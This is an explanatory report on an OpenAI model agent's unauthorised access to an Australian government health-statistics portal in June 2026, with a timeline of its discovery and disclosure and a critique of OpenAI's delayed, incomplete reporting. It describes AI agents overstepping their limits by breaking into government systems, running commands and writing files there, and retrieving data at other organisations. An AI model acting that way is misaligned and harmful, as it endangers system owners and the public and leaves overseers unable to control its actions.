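After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI reviewed its earlier tests and found that a model had gained unauthorised access to Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a government portal for health spending statistics. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Agent Hacked Australian Government Website, Albanese Says* dates the access to 18 June 2026. KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) gives 18 July, but OpenAI's statement also puts it in June.

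| Date | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 18 June | The model gains access | 0 |
| Mid-August | OpenAI's review finds the activity | About 58 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public government inbox | 84 |
| 22 September | OpenAI gives officials a technical briefing | 96 |
| 24 September | Australia's prime minister announces the breach | 98 |

For the first eight weeks, apparently nobody at OpenAI or in the Australian government knew about the access. OpenAI had kept enough evidence to find the access in August, but it began looking only after the Hugging Face attack. The government's systems didn't detect the access, and an inquiry will examine why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

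OpenAI told NDTV Profit that it spent the time between the discovery and 10 September checking the facts and establishing what information the model had accessed. Some checking was reasonable, since a false report could have sent officials looking for a breach that never happened. But OpenAI could have sent a short warning in August and the details later. Checking also doesn't explain why it wrote to a general email address. OpenAI has since apologised for its response, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026).

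Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, said that until the technical briefing the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done, according to KBIA. The government owned the portal but relied on the company whose model had broken into it to explain what happened. A forensic examination with help from the Australian Signals Directorate may reduce that reliance. The model ran commands and wrote files on the service, so the examiners will need to establish whether it could have reached the portal's own logs. No report suggests that it changed them.

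OpenAI's records also show only what its agents retrieved, not what they were entitled to see. Its statement covers three other Australian organisations, including the Victorian Department of Health, where agents retrieved survey statistics and details of how a reporting system was set up. OpenAI considers it unclear how much of this should have been accessible, IT-Online reports, because that depends on the department's policies. Only the department can supply the policy that was in force at the time.

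OpenAI said its review had so far found no evidence that the model accessed anyone's medical records. The value of that assurance depends on how complete the review was. ABC News' *OpenAI reveals another hack into a government agency in Australia* (2026) reports that on 2 October OpenAI disclosed a hack into another Australian government agency. Its September account was therefore incomplete.
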